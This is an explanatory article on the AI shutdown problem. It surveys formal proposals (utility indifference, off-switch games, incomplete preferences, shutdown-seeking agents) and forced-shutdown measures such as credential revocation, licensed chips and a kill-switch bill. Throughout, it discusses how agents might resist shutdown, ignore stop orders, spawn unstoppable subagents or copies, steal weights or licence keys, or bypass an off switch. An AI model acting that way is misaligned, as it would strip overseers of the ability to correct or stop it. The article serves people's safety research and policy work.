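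Tyler answered that the utility function would not change, because the agent would have a single function from the start that assigned value to being gradually shut down at some point. If the agent erased its knowledge of its helpers, it would not have stopped properly, and it would rate that outcome very badly. He thought stopping was one of the simplest things a machine could do, though he didn't claim it was simple.

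This is a good answer for a machine with a set stop time. Under the formula above, a forgotten robot that digs 40 kilograms after five lowers the miner's utility by 40, so the miner has a strong reason to remember it. The critic would be right about a miner that valued all future gold until its designers replaced its utility function at five o'clock with one that rewarded inactivity. At four, that miner would expect to gain 40 kilograms by making sure it couldn't find the robot after five.

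Tyler's answer doesn't work as well for a machine that stops on request, because he wanted such a machine to value being off as much as being on. An indifferent miner has no reason to erase its list of helpers, but it won't give up even a gram of gold to keep the list accurate or to repair its radio link. The correction that makes it indifferent cancels the bad rating that Tyler's answer relies on.

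The penalty also has to depend on what the helpers actually do. If the designers check only the miner's own list, the easiest way for the miner to get a perfect score is to erase the list.

Tyler's replies didn't answer the questions about code and ideas. One possible test is whether something can continue the agent's work without it. Even a ten-line script that sends out the excavators every morning can do that, but a geological survey can't. Ideas are harder. If the miner has persuaded the village council to open its own mine, the council may continue digging after the miner stops. But to change the council's mind, the miner would have to do more persuading just after people had decided to stop it. It would be safer for the miner to tell the operators what it had done and leave the rest to them.

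### Helpers that accept shutdown

Keeping a complete list isn't enough if the helpers refuse to stop. A robot that values only gold has the same motive to resist shutdown as the original miner. Soares and colleagues therefore required that any subagents and successors also obey shutdown commands. Exact copies are easier to handle than new designs, because a copy of an agent that accepts shutdown should accept it too, although someone still has to send it the order.

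An agent that is indifferent to shutdown fails this requirement because it won't give up anything to make its subagents stoppable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that agents that learn their goals from people can also fail it if their reward function is wrong. Thornley leaves the requirement out of his narrower version of the shutdown problem, and Thorstad treats it as beyond the scope of his paper.

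The positive results depend on strong assumptions or cover only part of the problem. Holtman proves that his agent protects its shutdown rewards, but the proof covers successors and not subagents that work on part of a task.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends its single-step theorem to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The extended theorem bounds the probability of a safety violation even if the agent has learned its values slightly wrong. But it assumes that every new agent inherits an exact copy of the safety values, so it doesn't cover a contractor's agent with different values or a helper that an attacker has altered.

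The paper also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run a program and do something forbidden only if the program finishes. A method that could always predict such an agent's behaviour could also determine whether any given program will finish, which is known to be impossible. People can still prove that particular agents are safe, and the paper shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. But a helper could pass that check and misbehave later.

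*Corrigibility Transformation* gives the agent a reason to choose stoppable helpers. Suppose the gold miner expects 100 kilograms of gold from a fleet that nobody can stop, but only 90 from a stoppable fleet, because people might halt it early. The method lets the miner freely reject any stop order sent to its helpers, and calculates its reward as if it always rejected them. The stoppable fleet is then worth 100 as well. A penalty for creating unstoppable agents makes the stoppable fleet the better choice, and a small bonus gives the miner a reason to accept stop orders. The paper proves that the resulting goal also applies to any further agents that the helpers create.

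The proof assumes that designers already know which actions create unstoppable agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves a full definition of these actions to future work, and suggests that in the short term designers could include any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That rule would miss the ten-line script that sends out the excavators. Sixteen years after the forum discussion, the formal work still had no general answer to the critic's question about which pieces of code count.

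### A payment, a scheduled job and a second agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts. By 5 p.m., the agent has sent the bank an order to pay a supplier £8,000. It has also scheduled a job on the company's server to reorder parts at 2 a.m. every day, and asked a second agent, run by another firm, to negotiate a delivery contract. The staff then notice that the supplier's account number is wrong, and they end the agent's process.

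The agent stops planning and sends no more commands. Everything it has already handed over to other systems can continue.

| What the agent started | Where it is now | If staff only end the process | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The bank's system | The bank may still pay the wrong account | Cancelling the order before the payment completes |
| Reordering job | The server's scheduler | The job runs at two in the morning | Deleting the job or blocking its access |
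| Negotiation | The other firm's computers | The second agent keeps negotiating | Telling the second agent or its operators to stop |

An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar payment example and warns that a quiet dashboard could make a problem look over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access as well as stop the agent's own processes. In this case, cutting off the company's server might keep the reordering job from placing an order, but it wouldn't recall a payment order that had already reached the bank.

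Under Tyler's plan, the agent would enter a quiescent state before the staff ended its process. It would try to cancel the payment, delete the scheduled job and tell the second agent to stop. This makes sense if the agent has made an honest mistake, since it knows what it has started. But if the staff no longer trust it, the agent could use the ten minutes it has for cleanup to send another payment.

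The staff could end the process immediately and do the cleanup themselves if the company kept a log of every order, job and delegation where the agent couldn't alter it. They would know to call the bank, check the scheduler and contact the other firm. But if the second agent had already passed part of the negotiation to a third, the company's log wouldn't show it, and the staff would have to rely on the other firm to track it down.

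## What other reasons could an agent have to accept shutdown?

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair its off switch or keep an accurate list of its helpers. Researchers have looked for agents with a better reason to cooperate. An agent might let people stop it because it thinks they know something it doesn't. It might never compare long runs with short ones, and so never give anything up to run longer. Or it might want to be off.

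### An agent that isn't sure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative. It can act without asking, which is worth *U*, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also defer, which means it tells the person its plan and waits to see whether they switch it off.

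A rational person who knows *U* lets the robot act if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth whichever is larger, *U* or zero. A robot that doesn't defer has to go by the average, so it acts if the expected value of *U* is positive and switches itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This gain is never negative. The larger of *U* and zero is always at least *U* and at least zero, so its average is at least *E[U]* and at least zero. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, the gain is above zero and deferring is its best option.

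Suppose the gold miner's goal is now to give its owners what they want, and it has found gold under a forest. The owners are equally likely to want the gold, which makes digging worth +10 to them, or to prefer keeping the forest, which makes digging worth −10. Digging without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 on average, the same as if the miner switched itself off. If the miner asks first, it digs only when the owners want it to, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average.

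This miner would spend 1 to repair the radio link that carries the stop order, because without the link it would lose the 5. So uncertainty can give an agent a reason to look after its off switch, whereas indifference does not.

The robot loses this reason to accept shutdown if the switch has nothing to do with what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person with lightning that might switch the robot off at random. Waiting for lightning is never better than the better of two options, acting or switching itself off, because a strike gives the robot no information about *U*. The robot therefore has this reason only if it treats a press of the button as evidence that its plan was bad.

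The table shows how the gain shrinks as the miner becomes more confident that the owners want the gold. In the last column, the owners are assumed to give the wrong answer sometimes, and to be equally likely to do so whether they want the gold or the wood.

| Miner's confidence | Digs without asking | Asks owners who are never wrong | Gain from asking | Stops asking if owners' error rate exceeds |
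|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

In this example, the miner defers only while its owners are less likely to be wrong than it is.

Designers could try to keep the agent uncertain, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who sells robots to customers with different wishes. Each robot gets a rough indication of what its customer wants. The designer can make a robot more willing to wait by programming it to trust that indication less than it should. Beyond a certain point, this made the robots less valuable to their customers, and the loss was larger when a robot had more actions to choose from. For example, a mining agent that learns nothing from its owners' hints won't know which of a hundred sites to propose.

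### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and a toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

To study ordinary mistakes, they modelled a person who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*, the gain from deferring is

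$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here *π(U)* is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and *π′(U)* is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices follow *U* closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot defers as long as the first term is larger.

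*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and this particular model of error, on the grounds that neither is usually realistic. It proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human mistakes.

It may take very few mistakes to stop an agent from deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a wrong answer is *ε*, asking is worth

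$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

If *ε* is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob books the hotel without asking.

Rob may still be happy to hear what Alice thinks. With an error rate of 2%, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while asking and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. In the original game, listening and obeying amounted to the same thing because Alice's answer was always right. Once answers can be wrong, an agent can value information from people and still ignore their orders.

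Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Correct updating takes so much computation that real agents could at best approximate it. An agent that knows this about itself can sometimes do better by refusing information. So can an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because evidence can mislead it.

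Neth accepts that an agent can rationally overrule people when they are probably mistaken, if it starts with reasonable beliefs about what they want. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify people's goals correctly. If the agent defers only when it has the right starting beliefs, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

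The problem is more serious when the agent is more confident. A miner at even odds keeps asking owners who are wrong 40% of the time. Rob is already 90% sure, and a mistaken booking would do little harm, so he gains almost nothing by asking. A superintelligent agent that has studied people closely might often be as sure as Rob, and a single failure could cause lasting harm. In another example that Neth takes from Russell, an agent is quite sure that people will accept a plan to stop climate change, so it carries out the plan without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

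### A mistake in the agent's own goal

The miner in the wood was wrong about a fact, namely whether its owners wanted gold. It was right about how that fact affected the value of digging. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens if this second part is wrong too. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which an agent learns what to value by observing a person.)

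In one of Carey's games, a safe action is always worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, and only the person knows which. In 90% of cases the AI understands these payoffs. In the other 10%, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it expects more than 1 either way. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since they can never gain more than 2 in a game, they lose overall.

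Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. The AI can treat the order as information about what the person wants, but by its faulty calculation, stopping isn't worthwhile whatever the person wants. The person can gain on average if the designers program the AI to obey stop orders without working out whether it should. The person then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the faulty AI a way to bypass the point in the game where the person could stop it, it did so and the losses returned.

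People use an off switch when other safeguards have failed, and a programming error can cause that failure. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small piece of code that engineers have checked, and not on all of the agent's beliefs and goals being correct. The off-switch game doesn't contradict this, because its proof assumes that the agent knows how to interpret what it learns. With that assumption, the proof covers an agent that merely lacks information, but not many of the design errors that off switches are for.

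*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the related worry that an agent of this kind must assume a person has a utility function and can only be uncertain about which one. People change their minds, contradict themselves and want things they later regret. If no utility function fits them well, the agent will still become confident in one.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide whether to act. Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, turned this into a general objection, which the article *updated deference* sets out.

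Suppose an AI is choosing between three possible goals and believes that people know which one is right. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers walk towards the off switch. The AI concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right. Pursuing the right one would achieve 100 and the wrong one nothing, so guessing is worth 50 on average. If the AI lets itself be shut down, the programmers will pursue the right goal less skilfully and achieve 70, so it prefers shutdown to guessing.

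But the AI can do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is right, and then achieving 100. It resists if avoiding shutdown and studying people reduces that 100 by less than 30. This can happen before the AI has finished learning, as long as it foresees that it will finish.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that the AI should let them take over because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The AI asks what the colour is, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

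An AI that had learned exactly what people want could safely stop deferring to them, since it would do what they wanted anyway. The objection concerns an AI whose final goal only resembles what they want. For example, if an AI's goal is to make paperclips and it is unsure only which colour people want, more evidence will make it more certain about the colour, but it will never discover that making paperclips was a mistake.

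One possible repair is to make the AI believe it can't learn any more by watching people. But it deferred to them because it thought their behaviour reflected the right goal. If their behaviour does, the AI can learn the goal from it and stop deferring, and if it doesn't, the AI has no reason to defer. *Updated deference* concludes that the AI would need to believe that even its fully informed reasoning would go wrong, except about shutdown. Nobody had worked out how to give an AI that belief.

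Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He stressed that the argument has to begin with an AI whose beliefs about human preferences start weak and gradually converge as it learns. He also defended having AI search for human values, using the analogy that writing down a method for finding square roots and proving it correct is real progress, even before anyone has found the square root of a particular number.

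Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would probably be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he thought this didn't help with shutdown. If the rule is perfect, people never need to stop the AI. If it is flawed, the AI learns what it can from them and pursues the wrong goal. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the AI's initial beliefs include what people really want as a possibility. If they do, and the AI interprets its evidence correctly, it may stop deferring only when that is safe. If they don't, no amount of evidence will add that possibility, as in Carey's game.

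### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but a superintelligent agent would know a great deal that its operators didn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that this difference in knowledge can stop an agent from deferring even if the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the agent wants.

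In one example, an AI has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it has a value of zero.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
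| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, so their best policy is to refuse if their computer runs the old system and agree if it runs the new one. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is for the new system, and refuse if their computer would crash. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

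The person is better off, so nothing has gone wrong here. But the AI has bypassed its off switch half the time, and an observer who saw only that would struggle to tell it from an AI that did so for bad reasons.

An obvious solution is to let the AI explain itself, and Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to tell the person everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partial measures can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the game, with three operating systems, the AI asks every time if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but if the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send slightly longer messages can have the same effect.

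The results cover a single decision and assume that the AI loses nothing by asking. They are still directly relevant to superintelligence, because people probably could not absorb everything such an agent had observed. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. A superintelligent agent that wants what people want might come close to knowing everything they know, and would then have little reason of its own to wait for their permission.

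### Never comparing a long run with a short one

Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences so that shutdown doesn't depend on what it believes about people. He starts from three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024), which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

One of these conditions is that the agent can rank any two outcomes, meaning that it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A slight improvement to one outcome ends exact indifference. If the miner is indifferent between stopping at noon and stopping at six, one extra gram of gold at six makes it prefer six and gives it a reason to delay shutdown.

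Another theorem concerns patience, or how much an agent cares about the distant future. Suppose that by resisting shutdown, the miner loses 5 kilograms of gold today and gains 90 next year. If it values next year's gold at a twentieth of today's, those 90 kilograms are worth only 4.5 to it now, less than the 5 it would lose, so it doesn't resist. A patient enough miner would resist, but designers can't easily solve this by building impatient agents, because an agent that ignores next year is of little use for a long project.

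Thornley proposed dropping the requirement that the agent rank every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The miner prefers 50 kilograms by noon to 45 by noon, and 100 by six to 95 by six. It has no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at six.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea, and still have none if the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast. If they had been indifferent, the breakfast would have made them prefer the sea. In the same way, a little more gold at six doesn't make Thornley's miner want to run until six.

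Suppose the operators will probably stop the miner at noon. If it resists, it loses 5 kilograms of gold but raises its chance of running until six from 10% to 90%.

| | Gold if it stops at noon | Gold if it stops at six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the order | 50 | 100 | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 |
| Resists | 45 | 95 | 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 95 = 90 |

An ordinary miner looks at the last column and resists. Thornley's miner compares the options one length at a time and rejects any option that is worse at every length. Resisting gives it less gold whether it stops at noon or at six, so it accepts the shutdown order. Unlike with utility indifference, the designers don't have to calculate what shutdown should be worth.

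The rule is weaker when resisting shutdown also benefits the agent in another way. Suppose a fence that keeps the operators away from the switch also keeps thieves away from the gold, saving 2 kilograms however long the miner runs. The miner will then build the fence, because it ends up with more gold in every case. Holtman's simulated agent had the same weakness, and designers would again have to make sure that tampering with the switch leaves the agent worse off.

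Omohundro's argument about wasted resources doesn't rule out such an agent, because gaps in an agent's preferences don't have to lead to waste. A miner with no preference between long and short runs could swap a six o'clock run with 100 kilograms for a noon run with 50, then swap that for a six o'clock run with 95, losing 5 kilograms. It can avoid this loss by remembering what it has turned down and never accepting a worse run of the same length.

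Designers still have to train an agent to have these preferences. Thornley and colleagues proposed a reward for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agent does the same small task several times in a row, and each time it can affect how long the run lasts. It earns less if it keeps choosing the same length. In round *i*, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\times\frac{c}{m}$$

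Here *c* is what the agent collected, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *n* is how many times it has already chosen this length, and *λ* is a number below 1. With *λ* = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that collects everything it can gets 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95 in the second round if it repeats its first choice, and 0.9^−0.5 ≈ 1.05 if it switches.

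The agent doesn't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. It earns the most by choosing a length at random with equal odds, then collecting as much as it can in that run. Rewarding random choice is supposed to train the agent to have no preference between lengths, while the fraction *c/m* trains it to remain useful.

Thornley and colleagues tried this on simple agents that collected coins in small gridworlds, where pressing a button made the run last longer. The agents learned to choose nearly at random between long and short runs and still collected coins effectively. Agents trained with an ordinary reward consistently chose the run with more coins.

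This shows that the reward can produce the intended behaviour in a very simple setting. The agents learned a separate set of choices for each position in the grid, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would behave the same way somewhere new. A language model or a mining agent would have to carry the pattern over from training runs that last minutes to projects that last years. It would also have to choose at random because it has no preference between the lengths, not because it has learned that random choices earn reward in training.

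### An agent that wants to be off

Adding the same amount to all of an agent's rewards can change whether it accepts shutdown. Suppose being off is worth zero. An agent whose hourly rewards run from −2 to −1 does best to switch off at once. If the designers add 3 to every reward, the hourly rewards run from 1 to 2 and the agent does best to stay on for ever, although its ranking of ordinary hours hasn't changed. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found a similar shift in 2016 when they studied death in an idealised learning agent.

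Conitzer credits others, especially the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, with earlier versions of the idea of an AI that seeks its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson discussed arranging things so that dangerous abilities would give an AI access to its shutdown button, and offering it access as a reward for completing tasks.

Conitzer wants such an agent because most plans for an off switch depend on people. They have to judge correctly whether an AI should stop, and then act on that judgement even when they might prefer to keep its benefits. He proposes a safety valve that shuts the AI down automatically once it becomes too capable, much as a valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high.

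The AI's main goal is to be off, and its second goal is the work that people want it to do. It runs inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. The designers make the inner barrier weak enough that any AI capable enough to worry them can get through it, and they make the outer barrier as strong as they can. A weak AI can't reach the switch, so it does its work instead, while a dangerously capable one gets through the inner barrier and turns itself off.

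For example, if the designers worry that the AI could gain free access to the internet, they can make that access immediately give it the switch. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they can offer the switch as a reward for solving puzzles that require the same understanding of people but are easier than manipulating them. Developers have long used tripwires, which shut a system down when it does something suspicious. This AI wants to set off the tripwire, which an AI would normally have a reason to avoid.

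Suppose the gold miner values being off at 1,000 and an hour of digging at 10. It will spend an hour looking for a way to the switch only if it has at least about a 1% chance of finding one. After a few failures its estimate falls below that, and it goes back to digging. Conitzer expects that designers can set the rewards so that the AI soon gives up and works, and that companies will have a commercial reason to do this. He also suggests tests that an AI passes right away or not at all, because an AI that could pass through long effort might suddenly reach its switch after years of service.

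### What could go wrong with the safety valve

Conitzer describes his proposal as one tool among several and spends much of the paper on its weaknesses. Apart from the danger of a destructive shutdown, the AI might create other powerful AIs before it turns itself off, to make sure it has succeeded. Even if it could reach the switch, it might delay and first reshape the world to make its plan more certain or to prepare backup plans. Designers can tell it to shut down quickly and with little effect on its surroundings, but then they have to specify what counts as a small effect.

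The designers could also misjudge the inner barrier. An AI that can't get through it may still be able to talk to people and persuade them to do things for it. In Conitzer's terms, the barrier would then be too strong, because the AI has a worrying ability that doesn't open it. To avoid this, the designers have to think of every such ability in advance.

A more unusual problem is that the AI might help other AIs to shut down. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action partly by what it is evidence for, even if the action doesn't cause it. Such an AI could reason that other AIs in its position probably think as it does, so if it helps them to shut down, that is evidence that they will help it too. It might therefore interfere with other systems before using its own switch, even though it only cares about its own shutdown. Conitzer suggests that changing its goal to shutting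 down without help from other AIs might be enough. He admits that the problem may sound fanciful for current systems, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how an AI more intelligent than they are would think.

A more realistic worry is that training may not produce an AI that pursues the goal in the intended way. If developers have trained a model to complete every objective, and then tell it that shutdown comes first and digging second, it may put off the shutdown until it has finished digging. The treacherous turn is as much of a problem here as it is for an indifferent agent.

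Conitzer also informally states the conditions for the valve to work. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to get through the inner barrier. Developers must test an AI at or above that lower level, but below the dangerous one, before they build anything stronger. This AI must choose to use the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. If all of this holds, a weaker AI will switch itself off and the developers will stop before they build a dangerous one.

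The valve could fail if these conditions aren't met. It gives no warning if abilities jump from harmless to dangerous in a single step, and it does nothing if the AI has learned the wrong goal. The last condition concerns the developers. When an AI shuts itself down, they lose a product they wanted to use, and the easiest way to get it back is to strengthen the inner barrier and start again. Conitzer thinks this could be reasonable if they first found out how the AI had reached the switch and were satisfied that the ability was harmless. If they strengthened the barrier every time without these checks, they would eventually have an AI that could do serious harm but couldn't reach its own off switch.

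## Can people cut an agent off without its cooperation?

If an agent ignores a shutdown order, people have to force it to stop. They can end its program, block its access to other computers, or take away its electricity, its chips or the model that makes its decisions. Different people control each of these off switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

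### From one process to a whole data centre

The most limited way to force an agent to stop is to end its process, the running program that decides what to do next. Whoever administers the computer can do this with one command. But other software may restart the process automatically, and any copies of the agent on other machines will keep running, as will any work it has already handed to other systems.

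A company can also revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let it use other systems). Suppose the gold miner's excavators accept commands only from a program with a valid key. If the company cancels the key, the excavators stop responding to the miner, even if its process is still running, and to any copy that uses the same key. Blocking the miner's network connection is cruder, but it also cuts the miner off from systems that nobody remembered to list. Neither measure helps if the miner has a second key stolen from an employee, or a copy on somebody else's network. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks credentials, and claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

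The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice tells organisations to keep an emergency shutdown so they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The NCSC recommends this in addition to constraints such as sandboxing (a form of boxing) and tight limits on access. It also recommends logs that tie each action to a particular system or user, which help staff work out which credentials to cancel when they force an agent to stop.

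Earlier NCSC guidance, which CyberMaterial summarises, recommends that before deploying an agent, an organisation decide who has the authority to shut it down. It also recommends temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke once a task is complete. If these also expire automatically, they limit the damage when someone forgets to revoke them. With a credential that lasts an hour, a forgotten copy of the miner can use the excavators for at most an hour, unless the copy can renew it.

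Most companies that use AI agents don't own the model behind them. At each step, the agent's program sends a request to a provider's computers, where the model generates the next action. If the provider stops answering these requests, every agent that depends on the model stops making decisions, including copies whose location nobody knows. The provider can cut off one account or all its customers.

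But the provider can't stop a copy of the model that runs on somebody else's computers. Anyone with the file that stores the model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights and can't take them back once people have downloaded them. Thieves, or the agent itself, might copy weights that the developer meant to keep private. The agent's program might also switch to another company's model, although the agent might then behave quite differently.

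Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in the building, whatever software is running. The operator can do this. A power company can cut the grid supply, but data centres have backup batteries and generators, so someone has to switch those off as well. If the agent might have tampered with the software that controls the power, staff need a switch they can work by hand. Cutting the power also stops every other customer's programs in the building, perhaps including a hospital's records system, and doesn't affect a copy of the agent in a second data centre.

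### Chips that run only under a licence

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation, which Axios describes as an operating licence. Without it, the AI system would lose the computing power it needs.

In a simple version, the issuer would write a licence with an expiry date and sign it with a secret digital key. The chip would check the signature and the date, and stop when the licence expires unless it has received a new one. If licences last 30 days, refusing to renew them stops an agent within 30 days, which is slow for an emergency. One-hour licences would stop it within an hour, but a two-hour fault at the issuer would then shut down every chip that depends on it.

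An expiring licence stops the agent unless people renew it, whereas the other forced stops work only if people act. An agent that destroyed the issuer's offices would therefore stop when its licence ran out. It would do better to steal the secret key and sign its own licences, or to alter the chips so that they no longer check for one.

CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also said that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism. Even then, the mechanism would not affect chips already sold without it.

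### Which copies keep running?

Suppose the gold miner is a program on the mining company's main server, and it relies on a provider's model. It has made four copies of itself:

- Copy A runs on the company's backup server and uses the company's account with the provider.
- Copy B runs on a rented computer abroad and reaches the same model through another customer's stolen account.
- Copy C runs a stolen copy of the model in a foreign data centre, on chips that need a licence.
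- Copy D also runs a stolen copy of the model, but on older chips that need no licence.

| Forced stop | Who can use it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process on the main server | The mining company | The original | A, B, C and D |
| Cancel the company's account with the provider | The mining company or the provider | The original and A | B, C and D |
| Withdraw the model | The provider | The original, A and B | C and D |
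| Cut power to the provider's data centre | The data centre's operator | The original, A and B, if the provider runs the model nowhere else | C and D |
| Stop renewing all chip licences | The licence issuer | The original, A, B and C, once the licences expire | D |

Measures that stop more copies also harm more bystanders. Ending a process affects one mining company, while withdrawing the model affects all the provider's customers, and a general refusal to renew licences affects everyone who uses the chips. None of these measures stops copy D. Someone has to find the old chips it runs on and switch them off on the spot, and if the chips are abroad, that country's government has to allow it or do it.

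### Shutdown laws

The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), operates mainly at the provider's level. It would require providers to have a shutdown capability that includes cutting off all users or only particular accounts. The secretary of homeland security would have 90 days after the bill became law to turn this requirement into a rule. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

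Under these thresholds, a laboratory could build a very powerful agent and still fall outside the bill's definition of a covered company if it sold no access to its systems. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap then, but somebody would have to notice it before the agent caused trouble.

An emergency order could follow if an AI system hid its abilities from a monitoring system, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or unexpectedly caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would then verify. The order would stay in force during an appeal, and the appeal would fail if the secretary did not decide it within five days.

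Keeping the weights lets engineers study the system and perhaps correct and restart it, which was Tyler's reason for wanting an off switch. But a thief could also steal the weights and run the system elsewhere.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered by the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could hardly afford to refuse. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the maximum fine would be only 15% of that. The government could also take it to court, which might be the more serious threat.

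The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible for simulated attacks, because covering them would give companies a reason to test less. But Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the bill to an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. The exclusion presumably doesn't cover an attack on a real company, but the text isn't explicit, and a company facing an order would have a reason to argue that it does.

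A critic named Marlin told Computer Weekly that criminals could run "open or foreign copies no US order can reach". Marlin also warned that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who wanted to steal it, forge an order or demand a ransom. If a provider's model runs half the country's customer service, the button could quickly stop that service too, so the provider has to protect the button as carefully as the model.

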